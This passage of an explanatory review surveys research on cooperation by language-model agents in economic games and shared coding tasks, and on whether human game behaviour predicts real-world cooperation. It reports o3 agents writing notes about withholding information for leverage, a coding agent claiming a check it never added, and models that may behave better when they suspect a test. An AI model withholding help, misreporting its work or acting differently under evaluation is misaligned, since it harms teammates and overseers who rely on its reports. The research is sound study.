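The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game, and it rose in the three other games too. However, 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate by default rather than to weigh long-term benefits.

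### Differences between models and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These two rates are not directly comparable because GPT-5 Nano played other models and copies of itself as well as fixed strategies, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies, with a single trial of each pairing.

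A newer version of a model may behave very differently from the one it replaces. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that tested one version would need to test its successor too.

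Models with similar average cooperation rates can respond differently to incentives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round nine of ten, then never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate, as a selfish player with a reputation to protect would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round. It responded much more strongly to its partner's behaviour than to the end of the game, cooperating 92.8 percent of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a partner had defected.

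### Do reasoning models free ride?

If cooperation is partly a habit, models that work through the payoffs before acting might stop cooperating. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in a public goods game with seven agents, who had 20 tokens each and whose contributions were multiplied by 1.6. In each round, agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

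| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Decisions to contribute 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The reasoning models (the lower five rows) all contributed less than the others. o1-mini wrote in its explanations that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This is a response to the individual incentive, but it left everyone worse off. Groups of o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens per agent per round, about what agents earn when nobody contributes, while groups of GPT-4o earned 48.1. Retelling the game as a narrative changed little in the two models that Piedrahita and colleagues checked, Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini.

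It is uncertain whether reasoning causes free riding. The reasoning models tested all came from OpenAI and also differed from the other models in other ways. o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort, although its high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does the figure for o1-preview. Researchers who later compared 41 models found no general tendency for reasoning models to free ride.

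Reasoning seems able to remove useful contributions in one game and wasteful ones in another. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when Liu and colleagues let it answer without reasoning, but only 6.9 percent of the time when it had to reason first. That was the game in which reasoning reduced its cooperation most. In the collective-risk game, the two models that kept contributing long after the outcome was settled, Qwen and Grok, both ran without a reasoning mode.

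### Recognising the game or the test

Models' training data includes a great deal about public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recall a standard answer rather than work one out. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round is a textbook result. Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose contributions declined cited the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, far more often than agents whose cooperation grew. Either finding could come from recall or calculation.

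The neutral prompt in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* partly tests whether models contribute because they recognise the game, since it removed the game's name along with the loaded words. Most models' average contributions barely changed, so the name does not explain why those models kept contributing. They may still have recognised the game from its target and its ten rounds. Models are less able to rely on recall in OpenSocialJax, because its rules are hidden and they cannot have read them beforehand.

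A model may also behave better than it otherwise would because it suspects it is being tested. In alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, models sometimes state this suspicion. If it makes them more generous, cooperation rates from games will overstate how much they cooperate in deployment.

The game experiments do not establish that suspecting a test makes models cooperate. In separate studies, Liu, Affonso, Piedrahita and their colleagues analysed what models wrote while playing, but they looked for themes such as trust, fairness and free riding rather than suspicion of a test. Montero-Porras and colleagues told every model that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment, so the models had nothing to suspect. Knowing about an experiment doesn't guarantee generosity, since models in the collective-risk game contributed less at zero risk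 when the prompt described a paid experiment and a selfish goal. Researchers could test the effect directly by giving agents the same dilemma as a labelled game and as an ordinary work task, then comparing the choices of agents that mention a test with those of agents that don't.

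## Do scores in cooperation games predict how agents work together on realistic tasks?

Even if a model cooperates in games out of habit, its scores could be useful if the habit carries over to work. A company could then screen models with cheap games before putting them in expensive teams. In the most direct test of this idea so far, some game scores correlated with teamwork, but the direction of the correlations was inconsistent, and something other than cooperation may explain them. In other experiments, agents failed to work together even when their interests did not conflict.

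### Six games and 41 models

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. In the standard version of each game, ten copies of one model played in two groups of five.

| Game | Payoff to each player | Can a player gain by defecting if all others cooperate? |
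|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Twice the lowest effort anyone makes, minus the player's own effort | No |
| O-Ring | 20 if both groups produce enough, minus what the player withdrew | No |
| Collective risk | Savings, which all players lose with probability 0.5 if contributions fall short of 100 | No, if contributions only just reach 100 |
| Common pool | Tokens taken, plus a tenth of three times what remains | Yes, 0.7 per token taken |
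| Common pool with fines | The same, but players can pay to fine members of their own group | Yes, unless fined |
| Public goods | Tokens kept, plus shares of a group pool and a pool for all ten players | Yes, at least 0.6 per token kept |

The O-Ring game takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 200 that both groups share. The units raise the quality of the player's work, but each one costs the player 1 and leaves less for everybody. A group's production is

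P = 1000 × (share of the pool left) × (w₁/10) × (w₂/10) × … × (w₅/10)

where w₁ to w₅ are the withdrawals of its five members. Because the qualities multiply, one member who withdraws nothing reduces the group's production to zero. If both groups produce at least 50, every player receives 20. If all ten players withdraw the same amount, the formula gives these results:

| Each player withdraws | Each group produces | Each player earns |
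|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 8 | 197 | 12 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

If all players withdraw the same amount, the best amount is 6. A player who cuts back to 5 while everyone else withdraws 6 lowers their group's production to 46 and loses the reward along with everyone else. Nobody can gain by free riding at that point, so the difficulty is trusting the others to withdraw enough, as in a stag hunt.

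Models did much better in games like the weakest-link game than in games that are true social dilemmas. They came close to the best group outcome 64 percent of the time in the weakest-link game, but only 2.4 percent of the time in the public goods game and 0.5 percent in the common-pool game.

Some of these scores may be poor measures of cooperation. Several small models, including Qwen3-4B, tended to choose numbers near 10 whatever the game. They made almost the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, which counts as cooperative, and took almost the maximum from the common pool, which counts as selfish. In the collective-risk game, they contributed around 9 tokens per round, although ten players can reach 100 tokens in ten rounds by contributing 1 each per round.

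### From games to scientific reports

Kumar and colleagues then had each model analyse data and write a scientific report. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence: one prepared the data, one built a statistical model, one evaluated it and one wrote the report. All the agents in a run were copies of the same model. They could run code, leave files for later teams, send messages and ask an earlier team to redo its work. The researchers had generated synthetic datasets on animal populations, faults in industrial sensors, medical biomarkers and the mapping of natural resources, so they knew what findings a correct report should contain.

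All four teams shared a budget of $0.50 to $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote. If the money ran out, the report stayed unfinished. The researchers ran 17,388 of these projects under 3,473 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5.4 mini graded each report for accuracy, quality (sound methods and presentation) and completeness.

To link the games to the reports, they used a two-level statistical model. The first level allows for chance in the game scores. It treats a model's average in each game as an imperfect measurement of an underlying tendency, and pulls the less certain averages towards the mean for all models. The second level estimates

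grade = baseline + effects of the six game tendencies + effects of ability + effects of the set-up + noise

Ability covers three benchmark scores, model size and whether the model is a reasoning model. The set-up covers the task, budget, team size and similar conditions. The coefficients below show how much higher or lower the grade was, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model's game score was one standard deviation higher and everything else in the formula was equal.

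| Higher score in the game means | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort (weakest link) | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger withdrawals (O-Ring) | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Larger contributions (collective risk) | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More taken (common pool) | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| More taken (common pool with fines) | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
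| More given to the group (public goods) | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Models that withdrew more in the O-Ring game produced less accurate, lower-quality and less complete reports. No other score was linked to all three grades in the same direction. Models that took more from the common pool wrote less accurate reports but received higher marks for quality. Kumar and colleagues suggest these models may simply generate more output at each stage.

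### How good is the prediction?

In the public goods game, models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so the results do not show that cooperative models generally make better teammates. Even the O-Ring result is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues sometimes describe heavy withdrawal as disengaging from the team, but in this game a disengaged player withdraws nothing. Using a single coefficient also means that an increase in withdrawal from 4 to 5 counts the same as one from 8 to 9, although the first brings the group closer to success and the second wastes resources.

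The two common-pool games differ only in the option to fine, but their coefficients for quality are large and opposite in sign, +0.651 and −0.520. A likely reason is that models that take a lot in one game also take a lot in the other, so the formula separates their effects using small differences. As a check, Kumar and colleagues estimated the game tendencies first, without using the reports. The two coefficients shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum changed only from 0.13 to 0.16. The combined association is therefore more trustworthy than either coefficient alone. Most of the other results kept their sign and approximate size in this check.

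The margins of error are probably too narrow. The interval for O-Ring withdrawal and completeness, for example, runs only from −0.254 to −0.210. Each model has just one score per game, so the evidence on the games comes from 41 models, however many reports each one writes. But the formula has no term for other differences between models that affect report quality, so it treats thousands of results as independent even though many come from the same model. It also has to separate the effects of six game scores from those of five measures of ability using only 41 models, and the reported fit was measured on those same models rather than on new ones.

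Ability may also explain part of the link. The benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but not skill at using tools over a long project, which the teams needed. Unexpectedly, models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, wrote less complete reports, other things equal. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the benchmark, model size and the game scores. The same overlap could distort the coefficients for the games.

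The grading adds further uncertainty. Two experts graded 50 of the reports, and GPT-5.4 mini's grades differed from theirs by an average of 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of reports, but any bias toward a particular model's style would remain.

The project also gave agents little reason to free ride. The agents shared one goal and earned nothing individually. The shared budget could have forced teams to leave some money for later teams, but it rarely ran short. At the prices Kumar and colleagues charged, the average run cost less than the smallest budget, $0.50, for 39 of the 41 models. A larger budget made no clear difference to any of the grades.

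There is little evidence in how the agents dealt with one another that cooperativeness explained the results. Models that played more cooperatively in the games did not use significantly more cooperative language in their team discussions, although counting words could miss subtler differences. Prompting agents to consider what others were thinking made them play more cooperatively in the games. In the science projects, the same prompting raised completeness by 0.023, had no clear effect on accuracy or quality, and did not significantly change how often teams used one another's files.

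The games are short, so a company could still make modest use of the scores to decide which models to test further, but it would be unwise to choose a model on those scores alone. A round of all six games takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science project, and about 20 rounds are enough for a stable score.

### Unwilling or unable?

Agents may fail to cooperate because they are unwilling, meaning they could do their part but don't. They may also be unable, because they ask the wrong agent, lose track of the task or misjudge what a partner is doing. A low team score doesn't show which of these caused the failure.

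In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate them in a simulated office where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold at the start. A public directory shows who has what. Agents can request, send and submit as much as they like, and a sender keeps its own copy. Each agent earns $10,000 per completed task but is instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

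Sending information doesn't affect the sender's own earnings, so the setup is not a social dilemma. The best policy is to ask for all missing information, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. Software either sent all the requests, leaving the agents to answer them and submit their tasks, or answered all the requests, leaving the agents to send them and submit. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

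| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash agents did well once software asked the questions for them, so they shared when asked but were poor at finding out what they needed. The o3 agents had nearly the opposite problem. They did not reliably share, but they could ask and submit, since they did well once software gave the answers.

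The notes that o3 agents wrote before acting support this reading. About 39 percent contained language about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one note, an agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave agents nothing to bargain for. Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100.

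The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling is much weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same group. In normal play, its agents answered 95 percent of requests, and only 0.1 percent of their notes contained language of that kind. Automating the requests should have made the game easier, but output fell by two thirds. The agents submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which they had all the pieces, down from 95 percent, and failing to submit a finished task has nothing to do with withholding help. The volume of automatic requests may have distracted them or overloaded their prompts.

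The effects of the remedies also do not match the two kinds of failure neatly. Yadav and colleagues had classed GPT-5-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but its output rose 99 percent when they added instructions to ask for what you need, send what others request, and submit when ready. Payment raised it by 75 percent. The same instructions raised o3's output by 83 percent. Some agents that seem unwilling may not have understood that "cooperate" meant answering requests.

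The eight models show no clear relationship between general ability and output (correlation 0.16), although the study's title suggests that more capable models cooperate less. With so few models, even a fairly strong relationship in either direction could go undetected.

### Coding agents with compatible goals

Software development provides a more realistic test because running the code shows whether joint work succeeded. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents different features to add to the same program. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 such pairs from 12 open-source projects. For every set of features, the researchers wrote a version of the program that contains them all, so neither agent has to give up its goal for the other to succeed.

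Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25 percent of the time when building two features together. A single agent building both features succeeded roughly twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69 percent with two agents to 47 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. Some pairs agreed on who would edit which part of a file without discussing what values their code should use, so their changes merged cleanly and then failed the tests. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts closely and assigned each a main cause:

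- In 42 percent, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out.
- In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26 percent, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed, for example because one ignored a direct question.

A broken promise in this setting is weak evidence of selfishness, since the agent gains nothing by breaking it. In one case, an agent said it had added a check to the program, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working on a separate copy and could not see this.

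In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues found that the best models failed as a pair about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone, so the difficulty of the coding does not explain the failures. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, which shows that the work could be split, while agents solved only three out of ten.

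Newer models still have this problem. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents requests from different developers. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and the other wants an option for descending order. Both requests change the same line of code, but one new line can satisfy both. In these cases, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests succeeded 62 percent of the time, while two agents working in parallel succeeded 16 percent of the time. In tasks where the two pieces of code had to fit together, the single agent succeeded 86 percent of the time and the two agents 57 percent.

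The two agents in that comparison did not know about each other, so they can hardly have refused to cooperate. But telling an agent that it had a peer did not help significantly, and adding a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. As in CooperBench, agents talked about the right things but often read messages too late or strayed from the agreed design.

These failures call for different remedies from the ones that worked in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Sharing rewards gives an agent a reason to care about the group's result, but agents on the same project already have common or compatible goals. They need a way to agree on who does what and to check that the work gets done. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports a similar result from parallel coding, where keeping every agent's files identical in a shared workspace did not make their plans agree, and the improvement came from adding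 explicit coordination.

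## Do people's choices in such games predict what they do outside them?

Economists studied whether game results transfer in people long before anyone tested language-model agents. They found that people who contribute more in a laboratory game are, on average, only slightly more cooperative elsewhere. Some studies of people who live off a shared resource did find a link between their choices in games and their behavior outside them, and a game can predict better when it resembles the real decision, but both findings have exceptions.

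### Levitt and List's doubts

In 2007 the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave six reasons why people might behave differently in a laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, summarise them:

- Experimenters are watching.
- The players' choices are unlikely to stay anonymous.
- Context affects choices, and experimenters can't fully control it.
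- The stakes differ from those in real life.
- The people who take part differ from those who face the real decision.
- The game limits what players can do and how long they deal with one another.

These differences can distort both how much people give in a game and how they rank by generosity. Suppose that being watched makes everybody give £2 more. People then give more in the game than they would outside it, but their ranking stays the same. If only some people give more when watched, the ranking can change too. Most studies of transfer test the ranking, by correlating what the same people do in a game and outside it.

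### Measuring the same people twice

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, who came to a London laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day they answered questions about past good deeds, such as giving to charity. On the second they played seven games for money. In one, a public goods game, four players had £10 each, and the researchers doubled their contributions and split the total equally among them, so that a = 0.5. The other games involved dividing money with another player or trusting one.

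On the third day the participants did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins. As each one left, an assistant asked for one of five things: help carrying two boxes downstairs, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Of those asked, 88 percent carried the boxes and 70 percent lent their phone. Between 33 and 58 percent donated, depending on the cause.

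The researchers compared eight game decisions with the five situations and with a combined measure of donations, which gave 48 correlations. Only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. People who contributed more in the public goods game did tend to report more past good deeds, but the correlation was below 0.2.

The experiment can rule out a strong link more reliably than a weak one. Each person met only one assistant, so there were 44 to 73 people per situation. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant.

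The 2019 version of *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7 percent of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour in that meta-analysis were significant, and that the average correlation was 0.14. If both kinds of behaviour follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 54 percent of the people who are above the median in the game are also above the median outside it, compared with 50 percent by chance.

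The true average may be lower still, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a link than the absence of one. Among papers that reported significant correlations, the average was 0.27, according to Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*

A newer meta-analysis, *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?* (Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues, 2026), combined 299 results from 39 papers on whether people's generosity, patience and attitude to risk predicted their environmental behaviour. Overall, the link was significant only when researchers had measured these preferences in the field rather than in a laboratory. Generosity and similar preferences did predict environmental behaviour when analysed separately, and more strongly if the task was described in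 terms of real effects or took place in the field.

Economists also disagree about which behaviour a game ought to predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* that a researcher who finds no correlation can say the game was never about that behaviour, and one who finds a correlation can easily invent an analogy to justify it. They searched leading journals for real settings that economists had linked to the games. Nine papers on public goods games mentioned any. Three mentioned teamwork, three mentioned schemes of pay or punishment, and two mentioned charity. Donating to an environmental charity is therefore a fairer test of a public goods game than carrying a stranger's boxes, which is a rather poor one.

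### Forest users and fishers

The best-known positive results come from people who manage a shared resource for a living. In 2010 Rustagi and colleagues reported that Ethiopian forest groups with more conditional cooperators (people who contribute if others do) managed their forests better. In 2011 Fehr and Leibbrandt reported that Brazilian fishers who cooperated more in a public goods game exploited their fishing grounds less.

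The link should be stronger among forest users and fishers than among students asked by a stranger to give to charity. Forest users and fishers face a dilemma much like the one in the game every working day. The state of a forest also reflects what a whole group has done over years, whereas a single donation may depend on whether the person was in a hurry.

A standard formula from psychology shows how much this can matter. If ρ is the correlation between two underlying tendencies, the correlation that researchers observe is

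r = ρ√(q₁q₂)

where q₁ and q₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements. Reliability is the share of the differences between people that reflects something stable rather than chance. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.4 and that a single game and a single good deed each have a reliability of 0.35. The observed correlation is then only 0.14. Averaging eight measurements of each kind raises the reliabilities to 0.81 and the observed correlation to 0.32.

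Haesevoets and colleagues tested this with 178 psychology students, who played eight versions each of a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons game. The researchers compared the students' choices with a wide range of self-reported behaviour, from giving blood to commuting. Combining several kinds of behaviour strengthened the link between choices and reported behaviour for the first two games. Combining the eight versions of each game strengthened it a lot for the prisoner's dilemma and somewhat for the public goods game. The commons game, the closest of the three to a harvest game, predicted behaviour poorly however the researchers combined the data.

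Studies of resource users do not always find a link, either. Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, cite a study of subsistence farmers in Sierra Leone and another of small-scale fishers in Colombia. Neither found a significant relationship between behavior in the game and behavior in the real public good or fishery. Where there is a link, experience outside the game may have shaped choices in it. People whose forest group works well may have learned to expect cooperation and brought that expectation to the game.

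### Making the game resemble the decision

If context matters as much as Levitt and List thought, adding the right context to a game should improve its predictions. Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with a passive recipient. In successive versions, they replaced the usual student recipient with someone in real need, had players earn the money first, and had them deal with someone face to face. A few days later, the players crossed a university square where an assistant was collecting for charity.

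The correlation between players' choices in the game and these donations rose sharply as the researchers added context to the game. But the added context did not help predict which players would later click a link in an email to read about volunteering. Tailoring a game to one situation seems to improve its predictions for that situation but do little for others, even when they also involve charity.

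Goeschl and colleagues ran a similar test on public goods games. They gave 135 people €10 each and let them spend any part of it on cutting carbon emissions. The researchers used that money to buy permits from the European Union's trading scheme and retire them. The same people then made ten one-off decisions in public goods games. Cutting emissions brings the giver almost nothing and benefits a vast number of other people, so the games most like it have large groups and a low marginal per capita return. The benefits of a stable climate are also unequal. In the games marked "unequal" below, a contributed token was worth either more or less to the contributor than to each of the other players.

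| Group size | Return per token (a) | Payoffs | Correlation with climate giving, everyone | Students | Non-students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 15 | 0.10 | Equal | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 15 | 0.10 | Unequal | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 12 or 15 | 0.15 | Unequal | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 12 or 15 | 0.20 | Equal | 0.07 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.33 | Unequal | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 3 (standard game) | 0.40 | Equal | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
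| 12 or 15 | 0.42 | Unequal | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.46 | Unequal | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.53 | Unequal | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Equal | 0.05 | 0.14 | −0.07 |

The standard game's correlation of 0.14 was not significant. Among all participants, only the three correlations from 0.17 to 0.20 were significant. Goeschl and colleagues conclude that games predict behaviour better when they resemble the real situation, especially among students, but the pattern is inconsistent. Of the four games with large groups and low returns, the two with equal payoffs predicted behaviour less well than the standard game. The study also had only 43 students, one of whom the researchers excluded as an outlier, so the margin of error for the highest correlation, 0.37, runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.61. *What do we learn from public good games about voluntary climate action?*, a 2015 version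 of the study, described the two behaviours as linked, but by 2020 the researchers were calling them "only weakly linked".

People's choices in the ten games correlated with one another at between 0.43 and 0.85, but their average contribution correlated at only 0.13 with climate giving. Unreliable measurement of the games therefore doesn't explain the weak link. Both tasks took place in the same laboratory, on the same day and with the experimenters' money. Comparing the games with what people do at home, with their own money, would add further differences.

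Free riding carried over somewhat better than generosity. Of the 17 people who contributed nothing in any of the ten games, 10 (59 percent) also gave nothing to the climate, compared with 39 percent of all participants. This consistency, too, came mostly from the students. Members of the general public gave more than students in both tasks, but their choices in the games barely predicted their climate giving. Recruiting more representative players would therefore improve estimates of how much people cooperate overall, but would not make it easier to predict which individuals will cooperate.

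A game that can't predict who will cooperate outside it might still show what makes people cooperate more. Goeschl and colleagues note that telling people what others have given has had broadly similar effects in laboratory games, in the field and in decisions about emissions. They warn against assuming that other effects will also be similar across settings without knowing what causes them.

### Which differences matter?

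*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviews 165 sources and identifies seven differences between the games and real climate policy. The last column of the table summarises the evidence it reports on whether each difference affects cooperation.

| In most of the games | In climate policy | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Players start with no history and can't communicate | People know that current efforts fall short, and they can talk | Yes, in some experiments |
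| The goal is abstract, such as a general climate fund | Choices concern transport, energy, farming and so on | No direct comparison |
| Players receive the benefit as private money | The benefit is a true public good | No direct comparison |
| Players cooperate by giving money | People often cooperate by refraining from something, or with time and effort | Tentative |
| Players choose directly between themselves and the group | Emissions are a side effect that people may not notice | Not established |
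| The group must reach a target to avert a catastrophe | Harm is already occurring and varies by time and place | Not established |
| Everyone cooperates in the same way | A farmer and a commuter cooperate differently | Not established |

The first difference has the best support. Only 17 of the studies let players communicate, although communication can raise cooperation. In several experiments, giving players a good or bad starting point changed how much they contributed. There is also some evidence that the form of the contribution affects cooperation. People contributed less and free rode more when they had to give effort instead of money, and groups seemed to find it harder to reach a target when members could take from the pool as well as give to it.

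For the remaining differences, Martin and colleagues suggest asking whether the game has the same basic incentives and information as the real problem. By that test, games with a target fit treaty negotiations, common-pool games fit resource overuse, and public goods games fit local projects with visible shared gains, such as a neighbourhood energy scheme. A game that fits one of these problems may be a bad model of another.

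### Are some contributors just confused?

Games would also predict badly if some players contributed by mistake. In repeated public goods games, contributions usually start at around half of what players have and then fall. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* sets out two explanations for the decline. Players may be willing to cooperate but become disappointed when others contribute less than hoped. Or they may misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money.

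In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West found a way to tell the explanations apart. Players who learn from their own payoffs should learn faster when those payoffs depend more on what they themselves do. In a group of n players with marginal per capita return a, the share of the possible variation in a player's payoff that the player controls is

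i = (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + a(n − 1))

A player loses 1 − a by contributing everything and can gain at most a(n − 1) from the others. With a = 0.4, a player controls 43 percent of the variation in their own payoff in a group of three, but only 12 percent in a group of twelve.

Burton-Chellew and West first tested the idea on people who didn't know they were in a group, and who put money into a "black box" and saw what came back. Over 16 rounds, contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent when players controlled 43 percent of the variation in their returns, but ended at just over 50 percent when they controlled 11 or 12 percent. Burton-Chellew and West then analysed 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions began at 49 percent and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, and they fell faster in games where players had more control.

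Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In ten games where contributing everything was best for the individual as well as the group, players began by contributing only about 66 percent. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* describes two experiments in which people played with computers, so no one else could benefit. About half of them still behaved as conditional cooperators, roughly the same proportion as when people play with each other. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, people learned to contribute less even when the other players were computers that chose at random.

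Defenders of the games have several replies. Some studies asked players how much they would give for each amount that others might give, and classified only 4 to 10 percent of them as confused. Players also usually have to answer questions about the payoffs before they start, although those in the computer experiments did too. When the return is high, a slow decline in giving could reflect generosity, since giving costs less, but generosity can't explain the same pattern among people who thought they were alone with a box. *The stability of conditional cooperation* also notes that cooperation seldom disappears. Confusion is a less plausible explanation for this in small groups, where players get clear feedback, than in large ones.

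Confusion therefore probably accounts for some of the contributions in anonymous token games, but nobody has settled how much. It might help explain why free riding carried over better than generosity in the climate study. People who contribute nothing have usually understood the payoffs, while those who contribute half may be generous, confused or both.

### People playing Clean Up

Clean Up differs from the token games in two ways that are relevant to these criticisms: cooperating takes time and skill instead of money, and players can see the river fill up and the apples stop growing. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues had 120 people play it in groups of five for *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). After tutorials, each group played 14 games of about two minutes each, and players earned half a penny per point.

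In seven of the games, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the remaining seven, the other players all looked the same and each player saw only their own record. Half the groups played the identifiable games first and half played the anonymous ones first. People cleaned much more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more. They also took turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that relied more on taking turns tended to earn more.

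Confusion can't easily explain this result, because the payoffs were the same in both conditions. If people cleaned only because they misunderstood the game, they should have learned sooner that free riders did better when they could see one another's records. Concern for reputation is a more natural explanation, but the experiment both let players recognise one another and showed them exactly how much each had cleaned. The second change might have helped them coordinate even if they didn't care about their reputation.

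The researchers then trained learning agents with a motive to look good. Besides apples, each agent received an extra reward of

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. With α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18, falling behind the group cost an agent 15 times as much as getting ahead of it by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added noise to what agents knew about one another's cleaning.

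Like the people, these agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. This is weak evidence for the model, since the researchers had rewarded agents for keeping up with the group and then hidden the group's record from them. The agents also took turns, which is more impressive because nothing in the reward specified it. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover than territories, because a player who sees a cleaner return to the orchard soon learns that the apples will run out unless somebody else goes to the river.

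Most earlier methods for making agents cooperate in Clean Up don't depend on whether agents can identify each other. Inequity-averse agents, for example, respond to how rewards are spread across the group, not to who receives them, so anonymity should make no difference to them. They could do as well as people in the identifiable game and keep cleaning in the anonymous one, where people cleaned far less.

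## What happens when agents meet the same incentives in real markets?

Everyone who depends on the river in Clean Up is a player, so cleaning it harms nobody. In a market, two shops that avoid undercutting each other are cooperating, like two agents that leave apples on a tree, but their customers pay higher prices. Markets are also a rare place to compare simulated agents with real ones, because businesses have used pricing software for years and some of their prices are public.

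### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

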